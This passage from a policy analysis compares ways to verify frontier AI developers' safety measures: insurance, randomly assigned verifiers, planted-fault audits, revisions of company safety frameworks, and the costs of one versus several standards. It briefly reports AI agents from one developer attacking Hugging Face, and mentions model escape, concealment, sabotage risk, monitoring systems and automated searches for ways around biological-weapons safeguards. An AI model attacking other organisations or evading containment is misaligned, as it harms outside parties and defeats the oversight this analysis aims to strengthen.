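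Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect such risks properly. He wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones, and he would keep public oversight of the dangers they can't price. He also argues that many precautions reduce both insurable and uninsurable harms. Better containment, for example, would help against breaches like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and against worse escapes. This argument is persuasive for cyberattacks and loss of control, but less so for biological weapons. The important safeguard there may be a model's refusal to help build them, which does little to prevent ordinary fraud.

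If every frontier developer had to pay part of the cost of any one developer's catastrophe, more money would be available to cover it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that this would also give each company a direct interest in its rivals' safety. Developers might form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done, or share safety technology. But five companies worth $50 billion each could lose only $250 billion between them, which is 5% of the damage from a $5 trillion catastrophe.

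Governments have usually taken on the risk of catastrophic losses themselves, as with terrorism insurance and the protection of nuclear operators (Trout, 2024). A government that pays for these losses has a strong reason to inspect the companies that might cause them, so insurance for catastrophes leads back to public supervision.

### Random assignment, pooled payment and planted faults

The Gujarat reforms deal with the conflict of interest more directly. A government could charge all top-tier developers a levy, pay verifiers a fixed fee from the proceeds and choose which verifier examined each developer, so that a verifier would no longer lose its client by giving a strict verdict. The FRONTIER Act would already collect fees from developers to cover the cost of registering them, so a levy would not be a large change.

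Developers would lose the right to choose a cheaper or less disruptive examiner, one of the benefits Ball and Hadfield expected from competition. But verifiers could still compete to satisfy the agency, which could give more work or higher fees to the most accurate ones, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The agency could also limit the draw to verifiers with the right skills, so that a specialist in open-weight models wasn't assigned a system it knew nothing about.

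Random assignment works less well with three verifiers than with the dozens of audit firms in Gujarat. A verifier would be assigned the same developers repeatedly, and its staff might hope to work for them later. Each change of verifier would also give more people access to a developer's secrets. Assignments lasting two or three years would reduce that exposure while still preventing developers from dismissing a strict verifier.

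The agency would also need to find out which verifiers were accurate without waiting for a disaster. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to check an IVO's findings, but the order can require the developer to obtain the assessment, so the developer might choose the second examiner too. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the readings never audited those plants, and everyone knew that any reading had a one in five chance of being repeated.

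Duflo and colleagues mention another idea, from a theoretical paper by David Rahman, in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, the agency could have a developer give a verifier a model with one safeguard switched off. The developer's staff would have to keep the secret, so the agency might sometimes use its own model instead. Unlike a real catastrophe, this test could take place several times a year and would have a known right answer.

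Suppose a careful verifier finds 90% of planted faults and a lax one finds 60%. If the agency planted ten faults and acted against any verifier that missed three or more, it would catch the lax one 83% of the time and wrongly penalise the careful one 7% of the time. In the earlier calculation, a verifier with two equal clients would choose to be strict if leniency gave it more than a 50% chance of losing its licence, so this test would be enough. A verifier with only one client would still need another reason to be strict, such as a large deposit that it would forfeit along with its licence.

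## Which arrangement corrects its mistakes sooner

Planted faults can show that a verifier's test misses a danger, but someone must then change the test or the rule behind it. Developers have revised their own safety frameworks much more often than legislatures have revised AI laws. However, some of those revisions made the frameworks laxer and may not have corrected any mistakes.

### How public rules change

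The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the harmonised standards setting out how to comply weren't ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, and postponed the rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

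Eight months is quick for a legislature to correct an unrealistic timetable, but the correction also delayed a protection for job applicants. The episode is weak evidence against public standards in particular, because private standards bodies were supposed to write the missing documents. The dates did not change for the duties on the largest general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risk.

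SB 53, California's frontier safety law, requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year based on outside advice, technological developments and international standards, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). But the department can't change the law itself. The legislature would have to pass a bill, which would normally take effect the following January, so even an uncontested correction recommended in January would take about a year. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so nobody knows yet whether legislators will follow the department's advice.

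The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have an Under Secretary of Commerce review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and the coverage thresholds at least every two years. Changing a threshold would require a public comment period, and the new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Suppose cheaper chips brought many harmless models above the threshold just after a review, and the Under Secretary waited two years for the next review and then took nine months to write the new rule. The correction would take effect more than three years after the problem arose. In the debate that Keith covered, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" when objecting to a proposal to preempt state laws for that long.

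The Under Secretary could use that slow process only to raise a threshold, not to lower one. If a model below the threshold turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover others like it. It is also unclear whether the Under Secretary could undo an increase that proved to be a mistake. The bill therefore makes it easier to correct a threshold that covers too many models than one that covers too few, although the second mistake could do far more harm.

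This may change before anything passes. Rep. Lori Trahan has outlined a new version of the bill, but its full text was still unreleased on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won majorities in both houses in that month's elections, so the next Congress may want a different rule.

### How developers have revised their frameworks

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of changes to its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The first version appeared in September 2023 and the second 13 months later. Revisions then became more frequent. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and version 3.4 followed on 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months.

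Some of these revisions corrected mistakes quickly. Version 3.0 had a threshold for AI that doubled the rate of progress. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI abilities grew twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, five weeks later. A legislature would probably have taken longer to amend an ambiguous statute.

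Other revisions are harder to judge. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of ways it had fallen short of its first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. It responded to the delay by allowing six months between rounds instead of three, which gave staff time to test more carefully but doubled the time a new danger could go unnoticed between rounds. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its stricter security standard had to stop. The standard now excluded sophisticated insiders in general, rather than only highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

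The most controversial change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came in version 3.0. Anthropic had originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Firstpost reported that the company dropped this promise in February 2026, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Under the new version, Anthropic instead publishes detailed safety goals and reports that quantify the risk from its models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

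Anthropic is, as it says, free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise to do so. Its reason for the change also supports public rules, because a law could make competitors pause too. The company could change direction again, since it plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

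Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. The latest raised the security standard for models that criminals could misuse. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that version, called it an improvement overall but described its governance section as thin and said the company still relied on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

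OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The second version added categories for models that could copy themselves or conceal their abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) explained. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken suitable precautions, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously, OpenAI had said it would release nothing above "medium". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, called the new version clearer about the danger of misaligned models inside the company but said it "isn't much of a commitment".

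In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the document still dated from 2023. OpenAI had changed its practices before the new text was ready. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes tighter isolation of risky work and a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. A written framework is therefore an imperfect guide to how quickly a company learns, though it is what outsiders can check most easily.

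### Why speed and direction are separate questions

The table shows how differently these revisions affected strictness.

| Revision | Change | Effect on strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | Stricter |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Added self-replication and concealment, dropped persuasion and relaxed limits on release | Mixed |
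| Anthropic, May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from its security standard | Laxer |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation | Stricter |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped the pledge to pause, added risk reports | Laxer on development, stricter on disclosure |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Raised its security standard | Stricter |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |

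Persuasion is the clearest case of companies moving in opposite directions. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped evaluating its models specifically for persuasion and said it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could be misused to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, as iTnews reported in *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Unless the companies' models or customers differed greatly, at least one of these quick revisions was probably a mistake.

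A public standard may then have influenced OpenAI. The EU's Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that signatories must examine. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law, and it has a heading for harmful manipulation. This suggests that a public process, though slower, can restore a subject that a private one has dropped, but the heading doesn't show how thoroughly OpenAI tests for harmful manipulation.

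The earlier model of mismatch cost shows how much speed is worth. Suppose a developer's models become more dangerous each year, so the best level of strictness rises by one point a year. A statute that legislators reset to the right level every three years falls up to three points behind before each revision. With k at $1 million, the average loss is $3 million a year. If a private body resets its standard every four months, the average loss is only about $37,000 a year, provided the body aims at the right level.

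If a private standard's writers always aim more than about 1.6 points too low when they revise it, the slow statute does better, even though it is out of date most of the time. In the earlier example, the best level was 8, but the developer preferred 4 because it bore only half the harm. If it revised its own standard every four months and always aimed for 4, the standard would stay close to what suited the company rather than everyone else, and the loss would be about $17 million a year.

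A law could try to keep the speed of private standards without letting developers loosen them at will. The FRONTIER Act would require developers in its middle and top tiers to publish a justification for any significant change to their frameworks, but they could do so up to 30 days after making the change. The public might therefore learn that a company had relaxed its safeguards only after the change took effect. A better rule would let companies tighten their frameworks immediately but require them to notify the regulator before loosening them. An emergency exception could let them remove a safeguard without prior notice if it turned out to be harmful.

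### Why tests go out of date

Tests need correcting more often than goals do. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR stated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If a statute required stricter safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours on those tasks, nobody could reliably say which models it covered.

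Suppose models' time horizons double every four months, and legislators choose METR's tasks as the test when the best model's horizon is two hours. Its successors would reach 16 hours in a year, making the test useless. A review held every two years might not reveal this for another year.

Tests can also be faulty from the start. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming test that developers use to compare their models, are broken. If correct solutions fail on the broken tasks, a model that solved every task properly would score only about 70%. A law that required extra safeguards for models scoring above 75% would then not apply to that model. A private standard with the same rule would have the same flaw, but the organization that issued it could replace the test within weeks.

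Private documents have the same problem when they specify particular tests. Anthropic's first policy named placeholder tasks for measuring how well a model could work on its own. About a year later the company switched to tasks it thought were better, and then had to report that it might have broken its own policy. An IVO licensed under the FRONTIER Act could face a similar choice, because it could lose its licence either for using obsolete methods or for departing from its approved plan in a way that seriously impaired its work. Replacing a bad test with a better one shouldn't count as a serious departure, but a cautious IVO might wait for the agency's approval anyway.

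Sometimes nobody has a better test. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. To avoid relying on those judgements alone, it had already committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable model. A law could likewise require additional precautions when a test no longer gives a clear answer. That would also give developers a reason to help fix the test.

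### When several standards fail together

Even a standard that changes quickly can miss a danger that nobody has noticed. The number of standards affects how many developers each mistake affects. Suppose five developers have similar models with the same danger, and any one standard has a 10% chance of missing it. If all five use the same standard, the chance that it fails for all of them is 10%. If they use five independent standards, the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

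The average number of developers with a failed standard is 0.5 in both cases, so having multiple standards changes only how the failures are distributed. Which arrangement is safer depends on how many developers' standards must fail to cause a catastrophe.

| Failures needed for a catastrophe | Chance with one shared standard | Chance with five independent standards |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10% | 41% |
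| At least 2 | 10% | 8.1% |
| At least 3 | 10% | 0.9% |
| All 5 | 10% | 0.001% |

Variety is worse only in the first row, but that row may describe the most serious risks. A person who wants to make a pathogen can try all five models and needs only one that will help, so four careful developers can't make up for a fifth whose safeguards fail.

Independent standards are good protection against failures shared across developers' models, which matter more when people depend on those models for essential work. Suppose models had a hidden tendency to add security flaws to the software they wrote for hospitals. If only one developer's models did this, hospitals could switch to another developer's models and use them to repair the damage. But if every developer had passed the same faulty test, there might be no safe model to switch to.

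A single standard can also get some of the benefit of variety by requiring two independent tests of every model and acting on a warning from either. If each test misses the danger 10% of the time, both miss it only 1% of the time. The chance of a catastrophe is then 1% whether it takes one developer or all five to cause it. Using two tests would raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10% of safe models, the pair flags 19%. Even so, applying both tests to everyone protects much better against biological weapons than letting each developer pick one.

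### Whether private standards would be independent

Five separate standards can share a blind spot. Suppose each misses a danger 10% of the time, and half of those misses come from a blind spot common to all five. The chance that all five miss it is then 5%, rather than the one in 100,000 it would be if their misses were independent. The chance that at least one misses it is still about 27%. Developers would lose most of the protection against common failure and still be much more exposed to a single failure than under one standard.

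There are good reasons to expect developers' safety policies to share blind spots. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea of such a policy to METR's own work in 2023 and lists twelve developers that have since published one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says it draws on the wider discussion of such frameworks. California requires developers to describe how they have incorporated national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, and the FRONTIER Act would require something similar. These requirements spread good ideas among developers, but would also spread any mistake that became accepted practice.

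Public standards aren't fully independent of private ones either. GovAI notes that the developers' frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. If the companies had overlooked a type of danger in 2023, legislators who copied their approach could have overlooked it too.

Verifiers might also share tests and staff. The FRONTIER Act would let IVOs subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, although the IVO would remain responsible for the result. This makes sense when few people can run a laboratory trial with novices. But if three IVOs hired the same laboratory, a flaw in its trial would affect all three. The Under Secretary could look for shared subcontractors when granting licences, because each applicant would have to name those it proposed to use.

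Competition can also make failures spread. OpenAI's 2025 framework did not rule out releasing a critical-risk model after a rival had done so. If one developer's standard wrongly passed such a model, other developers could relax their own limits in response, so standards that started out independent might still fail together.

Differences such as the one over persuasion show that companies make some judgements independently, but their tests could still miss the same dangers. If private testers miss something, government experts with secret information about weapons are more likely to notice it than another private team trained on the same published benchmarks. An agency that wants independent checks should therefore judge verifiers' independence by their methods and sources of information rather than by how many verifiers there are.

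### Whether rival verifiers would share what they learn

Having multiple standards could be an advantage if the bodies that set them shared warnings. If five bodies independently examined the same danger and each had a 10% chance of missing it, the chance that all five would miss it would be one in 100,000. Any body that noticed the danger could warn the others, and all five developers could then fix the problem. Without sharing, there is a 41% chance that at least one developer remains exposed, even if the other four know what is wrong.

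A verifier that discovers a danger may want to announce it to show how good its tests are. But it has a commercial reason to keep the method secret, since it competes by selling better tests. Public safety also requires some secrecy, because publishing how to get round a model's safeguards would help attackers.

Developers already publish some of what they learn. Anthropic has listed its own shortcomings, and it reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards almost three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic's record of former goals compares this system with the company's rewards for outside testers.

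 Other developers can learn from this that automation works, but they would gain much more from the system itself.

The FRONTIER Act would put the Under Secretary in a good position to pass on warnings. Each IVO would send its full report to the government and to the developer it had assessed, while rival IVOs would see only the redacted copy that the developer published. The Under Secretary would also report to Congress every year from 2028 on serious safety incidents, with details anonymised and trade secrets removed, but these reports would be too late and too vague to help an IVO fix its tests.

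The agency could instead license IVOs on the condition that they share their findings promptly. An IVO that found a new danger would tell the Under Secretary within a few days, and the Under Secretary would confidentially tell the other IVOs what to test for. To keep IVOs looking for new dangers, the agency could pay a reward to the first to find each one. The reward would need to cover the commercial value of keeping the finding secret, or IVOs would have a reason to report as little as the licence allowed.

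## What several standards would cost

Having several verifiers would add the cost of paying them to share their findings. Most of the other costs also rise with the number of standards or verifiers, though different people pay them.

| Cost | Who pays | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and updating standards | Taxpayers for a public standard; developers or donors for a private one | Number of standards |
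| Licensing and supervising verifiers | Taxpayers, or verifiers through fees | Number of verifiers |
| Examinations | Developers, and eventually their customers | Number of examinations per developer |
| Access and security | Developers and verifiers, and the public if dangerous material leaks | Number of organisations with access |
| Translation between standards | Regulators | Number of pairs of standards |
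| Lost comparability | Buyers, insurers, courts and people who sue | Number of standards in use |

Under the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom describes as setting one public standard, government would write the required outcome only once. But each verifier would design its own tests, and test design is much of the expense, so three verifiers could cost nearly as much as three complete standards.

### What governments expect to spend

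In August 2026 the California Assembly's appropriations committee analyzed the version of SB 813 in which a state commission would have written voluntary AI standards. In the analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, the committee described the ongoing cost as unknown but "likely totaling tens of millions of dollars". The state would have had to hire AI experts to turn a working group's advice into standards, take them through formal rulemaking and update them as the industry changed. A private body could skip the rulemaking but would still need the experts. The commission's standards would have covered all kinds of AI, so a standard for a few frontier developers might cost less.

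Legislators dropped the commission later that month, and the next analysis listed the cost as "Unknown". The change probably saved the state money, but IVOs will still have to develop or adopt their own methods and recover the cost from the companies that hire them.

Registering auditors is cheaper. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) cites a state agency's estimate that enrolling AI auditors and handling complaints about them would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. A later version of that bill became law on the same day as SB 813, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law requires a registry by January 2029 and uses auditors' annual fees to help fund it. If fees had to cover $5 million a year, 100 auditors would pay $50,000 each, but ten would pay $500,000 each. A registry does much less than the supervision frontier verifiers would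 need, because it doesn't repeat their tests or plant faults for them to find.

Several standards could also cost the courts money. According to CalMatters, an analysis of an earlier version of SB 813, which would have given certified developers a legal presumption in their favour, put the staff cost of an eight-hour court day at about $10,500. If two rival certificates led to a 20-day trial over which one reflected reasonable care, court staff would cost about $210,000 at that rate. The lawyers and expert witnesses would probably cost far more.

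Other official figures are less useful. The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sets aside $25,000 only to study the idea. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Those estimates are for products such as recruitment software and are of little use for estimating compliance costs for a model that costs hundreds of millions to train.

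The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's cost after a committee approves it, and LegiScan lists no action on the FRONTIER Act since its referral to committees in July. The closest figure comes from the June draft, which implied about $100 million a year for the federal testing body, roughly ten times the body's current allocation. That money would also have paid for the government's own testing, so it isn't an estimate of what licensing IVOs would cost.

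### What an examination costs

An investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows part of what a real examination costs. Two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the three used about $400,000 of API credits, which pay for running AI models. They relied heavily on other AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records of agents' work.

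METR took no fee and received the credits free. The $400,000 therefore excludes the investigators' salaries and the time OpenAI's staff spent helping them. The investigation covered one incident, while an IVO would have to judge a company's precautions as a whole. At the same rate, examining five developers twice a year would use $4 million of credits, and broader examinations would probably use more.

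A verifier that gets free credits from the company it examines depends on that company even if it charges no fee. Anthropic has suggested government money or a pooled fund to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Such a fund could pay for computing as well as salaries.

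Access also creates security risks. In August METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had stolen one of its keys to an AI company's models. A fault in an app METR had built largely with AI-written code silently switched off the login check, exposing the app to the internet for several days. The attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the models were already public and that METR found no evidence that the attacker had reached sensitive information. Losing a key to an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off would have been far more dangerous.

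More verifiers give attackers more targets, but each developer's risk depends on how many verifiers examine it. Suppose every verifier has a 2% chance each year of a serious breach. If one verifier examines all five developers, there is a 2% chance of a breach that exposes all of them. If each developer has its own verifier, the chance of at least one breach is almost 10%, but each breach exposes only one developer. Each developer's risk is 2% either way. If all five verifiers examined every developer, each developer's risk would rise to almost 10%.

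### How accounting lives with two standards

Financial reporting has had rival standards for decades. American companies follow rules from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), while companies in many other countries use international standards from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Both boards are private, and governments make the boards' rules binding.

In 2001 the accounting scholars Ronald Dye and Shyam Sunder argued in *Why Not Allow FASB and IASB Standards to Compete in the U.S.?* that American companies might be allowed to choose between the two boards' accounting standards. They thought competition could produce more efficient rules and make it harder for interest groups to pressure either board. Companies with different kinds of investors could use different rules, and investors could learn something from a company's choice. They also considered objections,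 including a race to the bottom and the difficulty ordinary investors might have in telling the standards apart.

At the time, a foreign company that used international standards and sold shares in the United States had to reconcile its accounts with American rules by showing what its profit and shareholders' equity would have been under those rules and explaining the differences. This took extra work by accountants and auditors, but the differences it revealed could be large. In 1993 Daimler-Benz reported a profit of about 615 million marks under German rules and a loss of about 1.8 billion marks under American rules.

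The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, voted in November 2007 to drop the reconciliation for foreign companies using the international standards. By then the two boards had spent five years bringing their rules closer together. The SEC required the standards exactly as the IASB issued them, so a country's modified version generally didn't qualify. It never gave American companies the choice that Dye and Sunder proposed.

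The precedent shows that two standards can coexist for a long time and that regulators can reduce the cost of translating between them. Translation would probably be harder for AI. Both sets of accounting rules produce a profit figure in money, and an accountant can explain why the two figures differ. No calculation converts a score of 40% on virology questions into the result of a laboratory trial with novices, so someone would have to run the second test and pay for a full second examination. Investors who distrust a company's accounts can also protect themselves by paying less for its shares, but people at risk from an epidemic have no such protection.

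### Accepting another verifier's work

Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts an examination done for another. In the simplest form, it accepts the verdict, so a developer that passes in one country needn't be examined again elsewhere. This is safe only if the authorities require equally strict outcomes. Otherwise every developer will seek its certificate from the most lenient authority, and the others will have given up their own limits.

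Under a more cautious form, governments accept one another's test results but make their own decisions about whether a model passes. Suppose a laboratory trial finds that a model raises novices' success at a task from 10% to 16%. Two governments could use this trial and reach different decisions if one allows an increase of up to ten percentage points and the other allows only three. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, do something similar with chemicals. They accept safety data from one another's laboratories when the work follows agreed methods, but each country decides whether to allow the chemical.

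Even this requires the authorities to agree on how to run the trial and to trust each other's supervision of the people running it. They also need a lawful way to share confidential results, a duty to report problems that appear later, and the power to stop accepting work from a verifier that performs badly. Governments might hesitate to share tests based on secret information about weapons, so recognition would be easier for tests of fraud or data theft.

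California considered a modest version. The Assembly privacy committee's July amendments to SB 813 would have told the commission to accept, where practicable, audits that developers had commissioned under "substantially similar requirements", provided the audits also met California's requirements. Someone would still have had to check that the audits qualified, but checking a report costs less than repeating the tests.

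AB 1405, as enacted, relies partly on the state's accountancy board. It exempts licensed accountants from some of the registry's reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, because the board already regulates them. If the registry agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must tell the board, which must investigate and report back. The board had warned that under the 2025 version, audits would vary in quality and cost, and that coordinating overlapping regulators might cost more.

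Such overlap can arise even within one government. California's technology department, which recommends changes to the state's frontier safety law, complained that the proposed SB 813 commission would consult many of the same people and might reach conflicting conclusions. The legislature could have solved that problem by giving one of the two bodies the final say on frontier models, but recognising private certificates would not have solved it.

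### The costs of having only one standard

A single standard avoids the cost of translating between standards but fits some developers badly. In the earlier example, the mismatch cost was $37.2 million for five developers with very different models, and adding a second level of strictness removed most of that cost.

Delay could cost even more. Suppose one agency has a single team that needs four weeks for each model, and three developers finish their models in the same week. The second developer waits four weeks and the third waits eight. If each week of waiting costs a developer $20 million in lost profit, the two lose $240 million in total. Three verifiers would remove the queue, but so would three teams in the same agency using the same test. The delay therefore justifies hiring more examiners but not necessarily writing more standards.

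A single standard also gives lobbyists one target, as Ball warned. If loosening the standard saved each of five developers $20 million a year, together they could profitably spend up to $100 million on lobbying for every year the change lasted. With five private bodies, each developer would have to win over only one, and would be that body's main client. The lobbying might be cheaper and harder for outsiders to notice.

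### An estimate for five developers

The estimate below compares one, three and five standards, each with its own verifier. Nobody has measured most of these costs, so every input is an assumption. The $20 million for writing a standard is at the low end of California's "tens of millions". The $5 million for supervising a verifier comes from the low end of the estimate for California's whole registry.

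We assume that an examination costs $5 million. That would cover $2 million for 20 examiners working three months at $400,000 a year each, $400,000 for computing and $2.6 million for a laboratory trial. We also assume that each developer has two examinations a year, the minimum for the top tier in the U.S. House of Representatives bill. To estimate the cost of lost comparability, we assume that 1,000 insurers, banks and other large buyers each spend $10,000 a year on advice about every additional standard.

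| Cost in millions of dollars a year | Assumption | One standard | Three standards | Five standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and updating | $20 million per standard | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Supervision | $5 million per verifier | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Examinations | $5 million each, ten a year | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Security | $10 million per verifier | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Comparing standards | $2 million per pair | 0 | 6 | 20 |
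| Lost comparability | $10 million per additional standard | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Running costs | | 85 | 181 | 285 |
| Mismatch | k = $1 million, government assigns standards | 37 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **122** | **182** | **285** |

One standard is cheapest on these assumptions. Its running costs of $85 million are plausible compared with the $100 million a year in the June draft, and are far more than the federal testing body's current $10 million. The estimate probably understates the cost of five standards. Five verifiers would each need a full team of 20, but with only two examinations a year, the teams would be idle half the time. Paying the teams for those idle months would add $20 million.

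The ranking depends most on k, the value of each squared point of mismatch. Going from one standard to three adds $96 million in running costs and saves about 36 times k, so three standards become cheaper once k exceeds about $2.7 million. Going from three to five adds $104 million and saves only k, so a separate standard for each of the five developers is worthwhile only if k exceeds $104 million, which makes it hard to justify.

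A rough calculation suggests that k could be above $2.7 million. In an earlier example, a developer had a one in 5,000 chance each year of causing a $5 trillion epidemic, an expected harm of $1 billion a year. In the mismatch model, the best level of precaution for the most dangerous developer is 9, and precautions at that level prevent harm worth 2k × 9 × 9, or 162k. If they prevented the whole $1 billion, k would be about $6 million.

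The next table shows the totals with k at $6 million, depending on who decides which standard applies. Where developers choose, they are assumed to bear half the harm, as before, and to pick the laxer standard when two suit them equally well.

| Total in millions of dollars a year, with k = $6 million | One standard | Three standards | Five standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government assigns each developer a standard | 308 | 187 | 285 |
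| Each developer chooses a standard | 308 | 372 | 591 |
| Every developer must pass every standard | 308 | 793 | 1,097 |

Compared with one standard, three standards save $121 million a year if government assigns them correctly, but cost $64 million more if developers choose. The administrative expense is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from developers choosing standards too lax for them. The two most dangerous developers account for about four-fifths of that difference, and the developer at 5 accounts for the rest.

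The last row shows what could happen if several governments each insisted on their own standard and accepted nobody else's examinations. Examinations would cost $150 million under three standards and $250 million under five. The larger loss comes from mismatch, because a developer that must satisfy every standard has to meet the strictest one, even if another would fit it better. Sharing test results would avoid most of the repeated examinations, but only an agreement on which standard applied to each developer would remove the mismatch.

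### Compared with spending and with the harm

These sums are small compared with what the largest developers spend. The FRONTIER Act's top tier starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, so five such companies would together spend at least $16.7 billion a year. Running five standards would cost 1.7% of that, and the additional cost of three standards over one would be about 0.6%. Compliance costs alone are therefore a weak objection to several standards for companies of this size.

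The cost would be a larger share of smaller companies' spending. Two $5 million examinations a year would equal 3% of AI spending for a company at the bottom of the bill's middle tier. A start-up that had spent $20 million training a model would have to pay another $10 million. The California Chamber of Commerce had such businesses in mind when it objected that SB 813 could subject them to several overlapping audit regimes. Its objection is reasonable for a law that covers all AI, but weaker for rules that apply only to the largest developers.

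The harm at stake is much larger than any of the administrative costs. Three standards would repay their additional $96 million a year if they reduced the annual chance of a $5 trillion epidemic by one in 52,000. An equal increase in that chance would add $96 million a year in expected harm to the running costs. No test can detect a change that small, so a more precise budget would not settle the choice between one standard and three. A government that could run one standard well for $85 million would need good reason to think that spending another $96 million on three would make a dangerous model less likely to pass.
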